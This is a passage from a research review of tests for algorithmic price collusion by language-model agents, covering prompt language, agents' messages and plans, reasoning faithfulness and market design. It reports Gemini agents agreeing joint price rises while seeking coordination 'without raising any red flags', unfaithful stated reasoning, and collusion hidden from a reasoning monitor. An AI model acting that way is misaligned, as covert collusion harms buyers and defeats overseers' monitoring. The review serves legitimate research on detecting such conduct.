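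The Arabic and Chinese results are harder to interpret because the prompts in those languages described the payoffs as penalties but told the agents to maximise a reward. An agent that took this literally could have aimed for the largest penalty. The researchers kept the contradiction so that their prompts would match an earlier protocol, and they warn against attributing differences between languages to language alone. Cooperation rates still varied across the other languages, from 24 to 43 per cent for Claude and from 57 to 80 per cent for GPT-5.4 Nano.

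The effect of language also depended on the size of the payoffs. GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more often in French than in English at the smallest payoffs (75 per cent of decisions against 45 per cent), but less often at the original payoffs (55 per cent against 86 per cent). A pricing test that compares languages at only one price scale could therefore reach a conclusion that would be reversed at another. Running the test at several price scales, as Fish and colleagues did, would help to detect such reversals.

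### Whether some models are consistently sensitive to language

The faulty prompts came from the testing framework in *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), which compared four older models in the same five languages. It scored each model by how much its average results varied between languages. Mistral Large varied the most, while Llama 3.1 405B was comparatively stable.

These scores are hard to use as a general ranking. Each is relative to the worst model tested, so a score of 1 does not indicate a large effect. Random variation also raises the score, because even a model unaffected by language would have slightly different averages in each language. With ten runs per configuration, some of Mistral's inconsistency could be noise, especially since its results also varied a lot within each language.

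*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reached a different conclusion using a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. Mistral behaved consistently across languages, while GPT-4o was extremely sensitive to the language used. The studies differ in game and method, so a low sensitivity score in one game does not show that a model will price consistently across languages.

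*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* (ICML 2026) studied strategies that can change over time. In it, 50 GPT-4o agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Their strategies were written instructions in English, French or Hindi, which spread and mutated over 100 generations. Cooperation survived in every language, but the French networks were the most volatile and the Hindi networks drifted towards defection.

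Each population developed its own instructions, so the wording changed along with the language. The results therefore do not show how GPT-4o would respond to one fixed prompt translated into three languages. They do suggest that small initial differences could grow if a firm repeatedly revises its agents' prompts.

### How language and messages interact

Gemini's switch from higher to lower prices in Portuguese raises the possibility that messages have different effects in different languages. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, tested this with GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. The agents exchanged messages before each round in one condition and could not communicate in the other. The researchers ran every configuration ten times.

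In the prisoner's dilemma, messages made Llama agents more cooperative in Arabic and in most English settings, but less cooperative in Vietnamese. Llama still cooperated more in Vietnamese than in the other languages. Messages slightly reduced GPT-4o's cooperation in all three languages.

Llama agents showed a different pattern in a second game, Battle of the Sexes, where players want to choose the same option but disagree about which is better. Messages generally helped them coordinate in Vietnamese and often made them slightly less successful in English and Arabic. The confidence intervals were wide, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, the results from the two games don't support the view that messages in Vietnamese generally help or generally harm cooperation.

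Comparing results with and without messages in the same language largely avoids translation problems, because both groups read the same basic instructions. However, agents in both this study and Neves and Bussmann's sent messages in the language of their instructions, so neither experiment can separate the effect of the instruction language from that of the message language.

### What carries over to pricing

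These studies are a good reason to test each model in each language it will use. They do not help predict whether a particular pricing agent will charge more in Portuguese, because none of them included Portuguese and their results vary too much between models and games to suggest a general direction.

Pricing also differs from the prisoner's dilemma in ways that could make language matter less. Most of a pricing agent's market data is the same in every language. The agent can also learn from the results of hundreds of periods, while the agents in the prisoner's dilemma had only ten rounds. If a translated instruction leads it to start with a poor price, it may use the data to correct that price.

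The agent's notes could have the opposite effect, because a difference in the first few notes can persist. If an agent writes "hold the price" in a run in one language and "avoid losing customers" in a run in another, it may follow a different plan for the rest of each run.

In a two-option game such as the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can only cooperate or defect, but in a pricing game it can also make mistakes such as charging more than the monopoly price, as one Sabiá agent did. Testers should therefore report average prices, variation in prices and the collusion index for each language.

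A tester could connect the two kinds of evidence by running the linear market twice, first with only two allowed prices, 6 and 8, and then with free choice of price. If language affects agents only when they can choose any price, the cause is probably how they search for a good price, not their willingness to cooperate.

### Why language might change prices

Translation can change an instruction's meaning. The Portuguese verb *explorar* can mean "explore" or "exploit". If the translated active prompt contained this verb, agents may have interpreted it as encouragement to exploit their price, not just to try different ones. Adding the active sentence raised Gemini's average price by 0.86 in Portuguese and 0.58 in English. The larger increase in Portuguese fits this explanation, but the figures come from single runs. The sentence cannot explain the gap between Portuguese and English neutral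 agents, whose prompts did not include it.

A model may also have learned different things in each language. If its English training text included more game theory, its agents might be better at sustaining high prices in English, but more warnings about cartels in that text might make them more reluctant to do so. A tester can check some of this knowledge by repeating, in each language, Fish and colleagues' monopoly trial and their question about undercutting.

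Number formats are another possible cause. Brazilian Portuguese uses a comma for decimals and a full stop for thousands, so 3,546.21 becomes 3.546,21. A model that mixes up the two conventions could misread its profit by a factor of a thousand. The program that collects prices could also misread an answer of "7,50". A translator might change dollars to reais, which could affect the prices the model treats as normal.

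Han, Huynh and colleagues found that changing the size of payoffs clearly affected cooperation. But in a small test of notation, writing payoffs with three decimal places instead of two changed Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's cooperation rate by about one percentage point or less. They did not test decimal commas, and other models might respond differently.

Agents may also follow instructions less reliably in a language that is less common in the model's training data. They might overlook the objective, answer in the wrong format or switch to English in their notes. Higher or lower prices would then result from errors rather than a different strategy. Testers can look for such errors by counting invalid answers and checking which language the notes are in.

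The same content can be longer in one language than another. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with an unknown number of rounds, Buscemi and colleagues found that Llama's messages averaged 723 characters in Vietnamese, 651 in English and 562 in Arabic. A limit on the length of notes or messages could therefore cut off more information in some languages, so it should be high enough that agents rarely reach it.

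### Testing instruction language and message language separately

A tester can separate the two uses of language with six conditions:

| Condition | Language of instructions | Language of messages |
|---|---|---|
| A | English | No messages |
| B | Portuguese | No messages |
| C | English | English |
| D | English | Portuguese |
| E | Portuguese | English |
| F | Portuguese | Portuguese |

Comparing A with B shows the effect of instruction language when agents cannot talk. When agents can talk, the effect of instruction language is the average of E minus C and F minus D, and the effect of message language is the average of D minus C and F minus E. If D minus C differs from F minus E, the effect of message language depends on the language of the instructions.

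Neves and Bussmann tested active Gemini agents only in conditions A, B, C and F. When agents couldn't exchange messages, their average price was 0.98 higher with Portuguese instructions (B) than with English ones (A). When they could, it was 0.83 lower with instructions and messages in Portuguese (F) than with both in English (C). If Portuguese instructions had the same effect with and without messages, Portuguese messages must have lowered prices by about 1.81 relative to English ones. But Portuguese instructions may have had a different effect once agents could talk. Testing conditions D and E would help to distinguish these explanations.

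All four conditions with messages should include a sentence telling agents which language to write their messages in, because otherwise only D and E would contain this extra instruction. Agents may still switch languages during a run, so the tester should check every message with a language-identification program. Runs in which agents switch should stay in the main analysis, because excluding them could leave a sample of agents that follow instructions unusually well.

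Real competitors may also receive instructions in different languages. A tester can study this by pairing an English agent with a Portuguese one and having a program translate their messages, so that each agent reads and writes in only one language. The program might turn an explicit price proposal into a vague suggestion, or the reverse, so the tester should save both the original and translated messages.

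### Checking the translation

Even carefully translated prompts can differ in meaning from the originals. Native speakers edited the machine translations used in *FAIRGAME*, but the prompt files still contained errors that confused penalties with rewards. Neves and Bussmann state that their Portuguese prompt had the same meaning as the English one, but they report no back-translation or other test of this.

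In a back-translation, someone who has not seen the original translates the Portuguese prompt back into English. The tester then compares the two English versions phrase by phrase, especially the objective, the time horizon, and whether the prompt requires an action or only allows it. This comparison would probably have revealed the confusion between penalties and rewards.

Back-translation can miss words with two meanings. A translator could turn "explore" into *explorar* and back into "explore" without noticing that a Portuguese reader might take it to mean "exploit". A bilingual reviewer should check each important phrase for other meanings. Replacing *explorar* with *experimentar preços diferentes* ("try different prices") would remove the ambiguity.

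Researchers can also test the back-translated English prompt as an extra condition. Suppose agents charge 6.4 with the original English prompt and 7.1 with the Portuguese one. If they also charge 7.1 with the back-translated prompt, the translation probably changed the wording in a way that affects prices. If they charge 6.4 with it, the more likely cause is the language itself or a second meaning in the Portuguese that the back-translation missed.

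Comparing languages is more reliable with several translations of the prompt. A tester could have three translators each translate the prompt into Portuguese, then compare the results with three English paraphrases. If prices differ as much among the English paraphrases as between English and Portuguese, the results do not support a specific effect of language.

The tester should first give every group the same table of numbers with decimal points and explain the format in the instructions. A second set of Portuguese runs can then use Brazilian number formats. The difference between the two Portuguese sets measures the effect of the number format.

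Testers also need to handle invalid answers the same way in every language, and they should report how often they apply that rule. In their prisoner's dilemma, Han, Huynh and colleagues allowed three attempts and then recorded an unreadable answer as defection. Under this rule, agents will appear less cooperative in a language where they give more unreadable answers. A pricing program that reuses the last valid price would instead make agents in that language appear to hold their prices steady.

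## What agents' messages and stated reasons show

Pricing agents produce text as well as prices, and the text can mislead a tester who reads it alone. What a passage can prove depends partly on who reads it:

| Text | Who reads it | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message to a rival | The rival | That the agents exchanged a proposal, threat or planned price | Whether either agent acted on it |
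| Private plan | The same agent in the next period | What the agent had in front of it when it set that price | Whether the plan changed the price |
| Answer to a direct question | The tester | What the model knows and how it describes itself | How it will price in a market |

Even an insincere message can affect the market because the rival may act on it, whereas a private plan can do so only through the prices of the agent that wrote it.

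### Two Gemini agents discuss collusion

Neves and Bussmann published excerpts from the run in which active Gemini agents exchanged messages in English. In period 17, firm 1 asked whether its rival had considered price collusion, and firm 2 offered to cooperate towards a small profit for both. Firm 1 replied that it preferred something more subtle than direct collusion. It suggested a next price increase of $0.05 to $0.10 and asked how much deviation its rival would tolerate. Firm 2 accepted the range and proposed allowing deviations of up to $0.15 if the deviating firm explained itself in the next period.

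This exchange contains much of what a price agreement needs, namely a joint increase and a tolerance for small cuts that might otherwise start a price war. If both firms charge 7 in the linear market and one then cuts its price by the permitted 0.15, that firm gains about 40 per period and its rival loses 75.

The agents repeatedly distinguished their plans from explicit collusion. In period 25, they agreed that tacit collusion was a natural outcome but that explicit collusion was not the goal. Firm 2 also announced a very small price increase for that period. In period 119, firm 1 wrote that explicit collusion was "off the table". Firm 2 warned that sharing price information could look like collusion and asked for other ways to achieve similar coordination "without raising any red flags".

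A program searching this conversation for refusals to collude would find several, although the agents were also proposing joint price increases. The refusals suggest that the model associates the word "collusion" with wrongdoing, without showing that it would avoid colluding. Whether such messages amount to a concerted practice is a legal question.

### How the talk compares with the prices

The agents did not follow the plan from period 17 for long, if at all. Increases of $0.05 per period would have raised both firms' prices from cost (2) to the Nash price (6) in 80 periods, but the rise took about 150.

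Median prices were about $6.80, half a dollar lower than those of similar agents that could not talk, and average profits were below the competitive level. A tester who read only the messages would probably have expected much higher prices and profits.

Neves and Bussmann attribute the slow rise to the agents' caution about price wars and collusion. This is plausible, but they do not compare periods or runs with more cautious messages to those with less cautious ones. They also report similar conversations between the Portuguese Gemini agents, whose median prices were below 6, so similar conversations occurred with prices both above and below the Nash level. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which Gemini pair charged less, so the published excerpts could be from the pair with the lower prices.

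### Sorting messages into hand-picked categories

To summarise the English conversation, Neves and Bussmann wrote phrases to represent 11 categories and matched each sentence to the most similar category. They measured similarity with TF-IDF, which represents a sentence by its words and gives more weight to words that are rare in the rest of the text. They report that frequent themes included mutual adjustment, requests for data, caution, coordination, and the avoidance of price wars and collusion.

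These results depend heavily on the choice of categories. The list includes avoiding collusion and raising prices gradually, but has no category for proposing collusion, cutting prices, making threats or rejecting a proposal. Because TF-IDF compares words, it could match firm 1's question about price collusion to the category for avoiding collusion.

Neves and Bussmann note that some themes were common because the prompt contained them. They give no counts for any category and analysed only one of the three conversations. Their analysis therefore shows some of what the agents discussed, but not why prices differed between conditions.

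### What GPT-4 agents wrote in their plans

Fish and colleagues used a program to form the categories instead. They split the plans from their main experiment into 88,419 sentences, about half from each prompt. An embedding model converted each sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings got similar lists. The researchers compressed each list to 20 numbers and grouped the sentences into 20 clusters. GPT-4o wrote a four-word summary of each cluster from the ten sentences closest to its centre.

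This is how they established that P2 agents wrote relatively more about undercutting and P1 agents relatively more about keeping prices where they were.

Automatic clusters also need checking. In the published samples, one cluster contains advice to stay within ranges such as $2.00 to $2.10 or $4.85 to $4.95, while another contains the same advice for ranges between about $14 and $25. The program seems to have separated these sentences by the scale of the prices, which the researchers deliberately varied. Replacing every number with a placeholder before clustering would help prevent this.

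The cluster with the second-highest share of P1 sentences is about reducing production costs. These plans may sound sensible, but they could not affect the market because the agents had no way to reduce costs. One agent planned to coordinate with a production team that did not exist.

Fish and colleagues also searched the plans for mentions of price wars. They found 239 sentences, about 0.3 per cent of the total, and P1 agents wrote 60 per cent of these. The researchers compared each sentence with examples of agents wanting to avoid a price war and examples of agents planning one, and classified 221 of the 239 as avoidance. The method sorted all 14 test sentences correctly, but eight of these were the examples used to build it, so only six tested it independently.

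Mentions of price wars are a poor guide to prices. Plans written under P3, the prompt that told agents to prefer earlier profit, were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars as plans written under P2, but average prices under the two prompts were almost identical.

### Replacing an agent's plan

To find out whether plans affect prices, Fish and colleagues changed the plans of GPT-4 agents partway through a run. They call this method implantation, and it has four steps:

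1. Choose a sentence to implant. The researchers selected three sentences about avoiding price wars from plans that P1 agents had written.
2. Reset a completed run to the start of an early period, keeping the original market history.
3. Replace one agent's plan with the chosen sentence and erase its insights, which might contradict the new plan.
4. Let the agent set a price, and compare it with the price the agent originally set in that period.

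They repeated this with each of the three sentences for both agents in periods 2 to 13 of all 42 runs, which produced 3,024 new prices (3 × 42 × 2 × 12). A second experiment used four sentences about undercutting and produced 4,032 prices. The table gives the average price changes, with the last row recalculated.

| Implanted text | All runs | P1 runs | P2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
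| Undercut the competitor | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |
| Difference between the texts | 0.077 | 0.070 | 0.083 |

Fish and colleagues put both overall effects at about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. The effects are closer to 4 per cent, given a monopoly price of 1.92 and a cost of 1. Each sentence had a smaller effect under the prompt that already encouraged the behaviour the sentence described. The researchers conclude that P1 agents were already inclined to avoid price wars and that P2 agents were already inclined to undercut.

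#### What erasing the insights leaves uncertain

The original agents had a plan and insights, while the agents with implanted plans had only one new sentence. Each price change therefore combines the effect of adding that sentence with the effect of losing the old notes. If losing the notes alone raised prices by 0.02, the price-war text would have raised them by only 0.019 and the undercutting text would have lowered them by 0.058.

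Deleting the notes cannot explain the whole result, because it preceded a rise with one text and a fall with the other. If the deletion had the same effect in both experiments, it does not contribute to the 0.077 difference between them. Adding a condition with a neutral sentence, such as a reminder to record prices accurately, would show how much each text contributed.

Other GPT-4 runs suggest that the agents' old notes matter, especially when both plans and insights are missing. With a single seller, agents found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when a program erased only their insights, in 11 of 12 when it erased only their plans, and in 6 of 12 when it erased both.

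#### What the implanted sentences test

All three price-war sentences also included an instruction. One was to avoid drastic price drops, and another was to avoid constant undercutting. An agent might have raised its price because it was following the instruction in its plan, without giving any weight to the risk of a price war. A tester could separate the effects of the instruction and the reason by implanting only one of them in each run.

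The experiment also measured only the next price, early in a run. The average increase of 0.039 is small compared with the 0.22 by which P2 agents' final prices exceeded the Nash level. Repeating the implant every period, or using it after prices had settled, would show whether such plans help keep prices high.

The thousands of observations also come from only 42 runs, and several new prices share the same original price. A t-test that treats the observations as independent overstates the certainty of the result. Averaging the price changes within each run and testing the 42 averages would avoid this.

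The same method would work for messages. A tester could reset the Gemini run to period 17, replace firm 1's proposal with a neutral message, and compare the prices that followed.

### Asking a model whether it will collude

In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 in ChatGPT, as a seller might, whether using it to help set prices would lead the seller to collude or form a cartel. The model answered that it would not, and described price coordination between competitors as illegal and unethical in many jurisdictions.

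This answer is poor evidence about pricing, even if it is accurate about cartels. The agents in the main experiment never contacted each other, yet their prices rose above the competitive level. Their prices also depended on the rival's instructions, which a model does not have when a seller asks the question. Fish and colleagues add that the answer may reflect sycophancy, language models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

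Refusals can be just as misleading. When the researchers tested models as the only seller in a market, two of three Claude 2.1 runs ended because the model refused to continue. In one refusal, it objected to potentially manipulating prices, even though it had no competitor to collude with.

Direct questions are better for checking what a model knows than for predicting what an agent would do. For example, agents confirmed when asked that undercutting usually increases sales. Fish and colleagues did not ask agents to describe their strategies, because earlier research had found language models unreliable at this. To find out how an agent would respond to a price cut, a tester can instead add one to the market history and see what price the agent sets.

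### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

A model can explain a decision convincingly without mentioning what caused it. Chua and Evans (2025) tested this in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* by adding cues to multiple-choice questions. When a cue influenced the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. A pricing agent might similarly attribute its price to market data and not mention a sentence in its instructions that had changed the price.

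Models' stated reasoning can be unfaithful even without planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on ordinary questions and found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

Agents also do not always act on the beliefs they report. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) asked models playing games with hidden information for their beliefs and compared these with the correct probabilities. The average distance between the two was 0.25 to 0.29, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). An agent that never updated its beliefs would have been closer to the correct probabilities. Where actions varied with the state of the game, they fitted the stated beliefs more often than chance for a Qwen model (by 0.19) and a Mistral model (by 0.17), but slightly less often than chance for an OLMo model.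 Part of the mismatch between beliefs and actions may come from the prompts, because only the question about beliefs described the opponent.

Asking an agent for its beliefs can also change its behaviour. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models chose differently when the prompt stated their beliefs about the opponent. A tester who wants an agent's forecast of its rival's price should therefore ask a copy of the agent, so that the question and answer do not enter the main run.

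#### Faithful reasoning and high prices

An agent that explains its pricing accurately may still not price competitively. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) studied nine models in markets with two and three firms. They compared the causes agents mentioned in their reasoning with statistical links in the market data. For example, if an agent accurately claimed to respond to its rival's price, the rival's past prices should help predict the agent's.

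In three-firm markets, GPT-5's stated links matched its behaviour best, but it charged more than the Nash price in both types of market. The most collusive model accurately reported its intention to cooperate but misdescribed which factors drove its prices. Lee and Park conclude that reading agents' reasoning is not enough to detect collusion.

The match for GPT-5 is easier to achieve than it sounds. With three firms, the comparison covers only which firms refer to each other and whose prices help to predict whose. An agent could count as paying attention to a rival if it mentioned that rival in about 2 per cent of periods, whatever it wrote.

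Agents that price very differently can also give reasons that look alike. *Position: Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* (2026) reports steering DeepSeek-R1 agents towards either extremely collusive or highly competitive pricing in ways that another language model could not detect from the agents' reasoning.

#### Testing reasons by changing them

Implantation measures how the price changes when the tester changes the plan, so the tester does not have to believe the plan. This partly answers the objection that stated reasons may be false. The method shows that this kind of text can influence prices, but not that the text fully explains any particular price in the original run.

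Other tests change the reasoning in different ways. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four from earlier research, all of which a tester could adapt to pricing:

- Ask for a price without any reasoning. If it stays the same, the reasoning may have been unnecessary.
- Insert an error, such as a false claim that profit fell after the last price increase. If the agent relies on its reasoning, its price should change.
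- Paraphrase the reasoning without changing its meaning. The price should stay about the same.
- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the price stays the same, the content of the reasoning probably did not matter.

Because language models vary their answers at random, a tester should repeat each version many times, including the unchanged one.

A tester can also change the factors that a model called decisive and check whether the model's behaviour changes as its reasoning implies, a test described in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026). Suppose an agent writes that it is holding its price at 1.80 because its rival has held at 1.80. The tester can change the rival's recent prices to 1.60 and update the agent's sales and profits to match. If the agent still charges 1.80, the stated reason was probably not decisive.

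People's stated reasons raise the same difficulty. Keppo and colleagues point out that nobody can verify whether executives coordinate through strategic reasoning or through habits learned from experience.

### How to code messages and plans

A tester should choose the categories using pilot runs and fix them before reading the main runs. Each category needs a definition, examples and, where possible, an opposite, such as proposing and rejecting a price increase. Coders should be able to assign a sentence to several categories or none. For instance, Firm 2's request for coordination without red flags both seeks coordination and shows concern about detection.

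Coders should not know which condition a passage comes from or what prices followed it. The tester can easily remove file names and instructions, but coders will still see which messages are in Portuguese. The tester can translate all the messages into one language for the main coding, then have bilingual coders check a sample of the originals in case the translation changed the meaning.

At least two people should code the same sample independently. Simple agreement can look high when a category is rare. If two coders each mark 5 per cent of sentences at random, they will agree on 90.5 per cent of them, mostly because both leave the same sentences unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

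kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these coders agreed on 96 per cent of sentences, kappa would be (0.96 − 0.905)/0.095, or about 0.58, which is much less impressive than the raw agreement rate.

A language model can code the remaining text if its codes match human ones on sentences not used to develop the method. Lee and Park checked their model's codes against human annotations and got an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 would mean no missed or false causal claims. The tester should report errors separately for each condition, since a coder that misses more proposals in Portuguese than in English could create a false language effect.

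When an agent announces a price in a message, the tester can compare it with the price the agent then charges. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) similarly measured how often agents announced one action and took another, across 18 models. In a pricing game, the tester should decide in advance how large a difference counts as a mismatch, such as $0.05. A mismatch may result from deception, a mistake or a change of plan.

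Studies should report every count of coded text alongside the prices and profits from the same runs, using the run as the unit of analysis. When they publish excerpts, they should also give the rule used to select them, the price each agent set next, and the average price for the whole run.

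## Designing a test: models, markets, runs and analysis

Wording, language and messaging are only some of the things that change prices in these experiments. The model, the number of sellers, the rival's algorithm and the layout of the price history can matter as much. A tester can keep these apart by working in a fixed order:

1. Fix the market, the information agents receive, and the Nash and monopoly prices.
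2. Choose the models and the rivals they will face.
3. Cross the factors, so that every wording appears with every language and channel setting.
4. Set the number of runs.
5. Write down the outcome measure and the analysis before the main runs start.
6. Analyse the results by run.

### Fix the market and its benchmarks

Both benchmarks change with the number of sellers. In the logit market that most of these experiments use, each unit costs 1 to make and each of n sellers charging the same price p wins a share of customers

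s = e^(4(2 − p)) / (n × e^(4(2 − p)) + 1)

The Nash price satisfies p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − s), and the monopoly price satisfies p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − ns). A tester can find each one by trying prices until both sides of its equation match.

Keppo and colleagues ran two to five patient agents in this market, all using a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs for each number of sellers. They compared every average price with the two-seller Nash price of 1.47, even though the Nash price changes with the number of sellers. The last two columns use the correct Nash price for each market.

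| Sellers | Nash price | Monopoly price | Average price | Published gap above Nash | Recalculated gap | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 |

Prices were still lower with four or five sellers than with two or three, as Keppo and colleagues concluded. But prices were not competitive with five sellers, and they reached the full monopoly price with three. The five-seller figure may be too low, because it averages the lowest price in the final period of each run instead of all the sellers' prices.

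The information that agents receive also needs to be held constant. Bichler and colleagues started with agents that saw every past price and charged about the monopoly price, then changed one feature at a time, with five runs for each change. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when agents had to choose from a grid of prices or assign probabilities to the prices on that grid. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full history with a summary, roughly halved the price index.

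Keppo and colleagues found a similar effect when only one of two agents could see its rival's past prices. The average price fell from 22 to 7 per cent above the Nash level. A tester comparing two languages should therefore check that translation has not shortened or summarised the price history in either language.

### Choose the model before the wording

A wording effect found in one model may not appear in another, and differences between models can be larger than any wording effect. Lee gave four models the same prompt and market, with 20 runs of 200 periods each. All four firms in a market used the same model. The table groups the runs by how they ended.

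| Model | Collusion index | Average price | Near monopoly | Partial collusion | Near Nash | Overpriced | Below cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 1.91 | 17 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 2.29 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 1.51 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | −0.15 | 2.62 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 2 |

The averages combine very different outcomes. DeepSeek's runs were a mixture of competitive and collusive ones, so its average index of 0.24 is close to the result of only a few. GPT's negative index comes mainly from the 14 overpriced runs, in which buyers paid more than they would have paid a cartel.

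Lee writes that the four overpriced Gemini runs all stayed at 3.00, the price at which Gemini agents always opened. This cannot be right, given the published averages. The collusion index at 3.00 is −0.40, so the other 16 runs would have to average 1.0, but the median run reached only 0.87. The figures are consistent with about two runs at 3.00.

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) also found large differences between models in *EconEvals*, a set of economic tests for language models. Their collusion test uses two sellers and runs of 300 periods. Agents call software tools to read past prices, write notes and set a price. The score is the price index over the last 50 periods, with runs below the Nash price scored as 0 and runs above the monopoly price scored as 1.

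The researchers also tested whether each model could find the best price as the only seller, in three runs per model. The standard deviations below come from the paper's reliability score, which is 1 minus the standard deviation between runs.

| Model | Runs | Average score | Standard deviation | Found the monopoly price alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 2 of 3 |
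| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 21 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 3 of 3 |

The newest model from each developer scored lowest, but this does not show that newer models collude less in general. Fish and colleagues note that GPT-5.2 agents in a separate experiment, run at high reasoning effort, colluded more than the GPT-5 agents in this test. Differences in model version, reasoning effort or agent design could explain the gap. A tester should treat the reasoning setting as part of the model and record it along with the model version.

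The single-seller check helps interpret a model's score. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.29 could reflect a mild tendency to collude or trouble settling on a good price. GPT-5 passed the check, so its low score is more likely to reflect competitive behaviour.

#### Comparing a treatment with the right baseline

Keppo and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition. They tested a ban on collusion on this model, not on DeepSeek-R1, so the results should be compared with GPT-5-mini's prices without the ban.

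| Pair of agents | Average price without ban | Average price with ban |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| One with less data | 2.09 | 1.44 |
| Both short-sighted | 1.05 | 1.03 |

The ban more than halved the price patient agents charged, while short-sighted agents priced near cost with or without it. Short-sighted DeepSeek agents had charged 1.47, the Nash price. GPT-5-mini agents with the same aim charged far less than was profitable, which suggests they had trouble finding the best price. Each model tested therefore needs its own check that it can price competently.

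The table also shows why a tester needs to measure both price and profit. Pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one lowered the average price from 2.31 to 2.00, which Keppo and colleagues interpret as weaker collusion. But both averages are above the monopoly price of 1.92. If both firms had always charged the average price, the collusion index would have risen from 0.14 to 0.96.

#### Which models these experiments cover

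Lee tested only the cheapest model tiers, Bichler and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, and the newest model with a collusion score in *EconEvals* is GPT-5. None of these papers tested the newest large models available in October 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Anyone deploying one of them needs to measure a new baseline, because results from the same company's smaller or older models are a poor substitute.

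### Choose the rivals as well

Most experiments match an agent with copies of itself, although competing firms may well buy different models. Lee tested seven mixed markets, again with 20 runs each. In six, two firms ran one model and two ran another, and in the seventh, all four firms ran different models. A run counts as settled if, in at least 45 of the last 50 periods, no firm changed its price by more than 0.005.

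| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average of the same-model markets | Difference | Settled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | +0.16 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | +0.25 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | +0.06 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | −0.19 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | −0.36 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | −0.15 | 2 |
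| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | −0.38 | 5 |

Mixing models did not reliably lower the collusion index. According to Lee, this is because prices fall from their opening level for about 30 periods and then largely stop moving, as Gemini and Claude agents rarely respond after that. Gemini agents always opened at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50, so prices in markets with Gemini started higher and tended to stop higher.

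This fits the results, but Lee did not vary the opening price. A tester could vary it by giving every agent the same invented price history for the first few periods. The allowed price range is also worth testing. Lee's prompt permitted prices from 0 to 5, and Claude's opening price was exactly the midpoint. If agents base their first price on the range, raising the upper limit could change where prices end up.

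GPT agents had a clearer effect on stability. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT agents settled, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without them. GPT agents kept moving a little towards their rivals' prices, and the rivals kept responding.

The differences in the collusion index are less certain. None remains statistically significant on Lee's main test after correction for testing seven markets. The Gemini and GPT result also changed sign between two batches of ten runs, from −0.30 to +0.43.

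A market's average can also hide differences in profit between models. When Gemini and DeepSeek agents shared a market, Gemini agents charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek agents 1.79. This small price difference led to a collusion index of 0.87 for DeepSeek firms and 0.59 for Gemini firms. DeepSeek earned more than every partner in the two-model markets. Lee reports that DeepSeek also ranked first in the market with all four models, but Claude agents earned the most there (0.16, against 0.12 for DeepSeek). A tester should therefore record each model's profits separately.

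#### Rivals of another size or kind

Keppo and colleagues paired their 32-billion-parameter agent with a 14-billion-parameter one. Prices averaged 1.78, almost as high as with two of the larger agents, but took 458 periods to settle, compared with 195 for two larger agents. A 300-period test would have ended before the mixed pairs settled and might have missed the eventual price.

They also had language-model agents compete against Q-learning programs. None of the 20 runs met their convergence rule, and they conclude that mixing algorithms disrupts collusion. However, the rule required the two prices to stay within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods, so a run can fail it when one firm cycles between prices, even if both charge well above the Nash level. Final prices were 2 per cent above that level when the Q-learning program had stopped learning and 8 per cent above it when it kept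 learning, but these figures again use the lower of the two prices.

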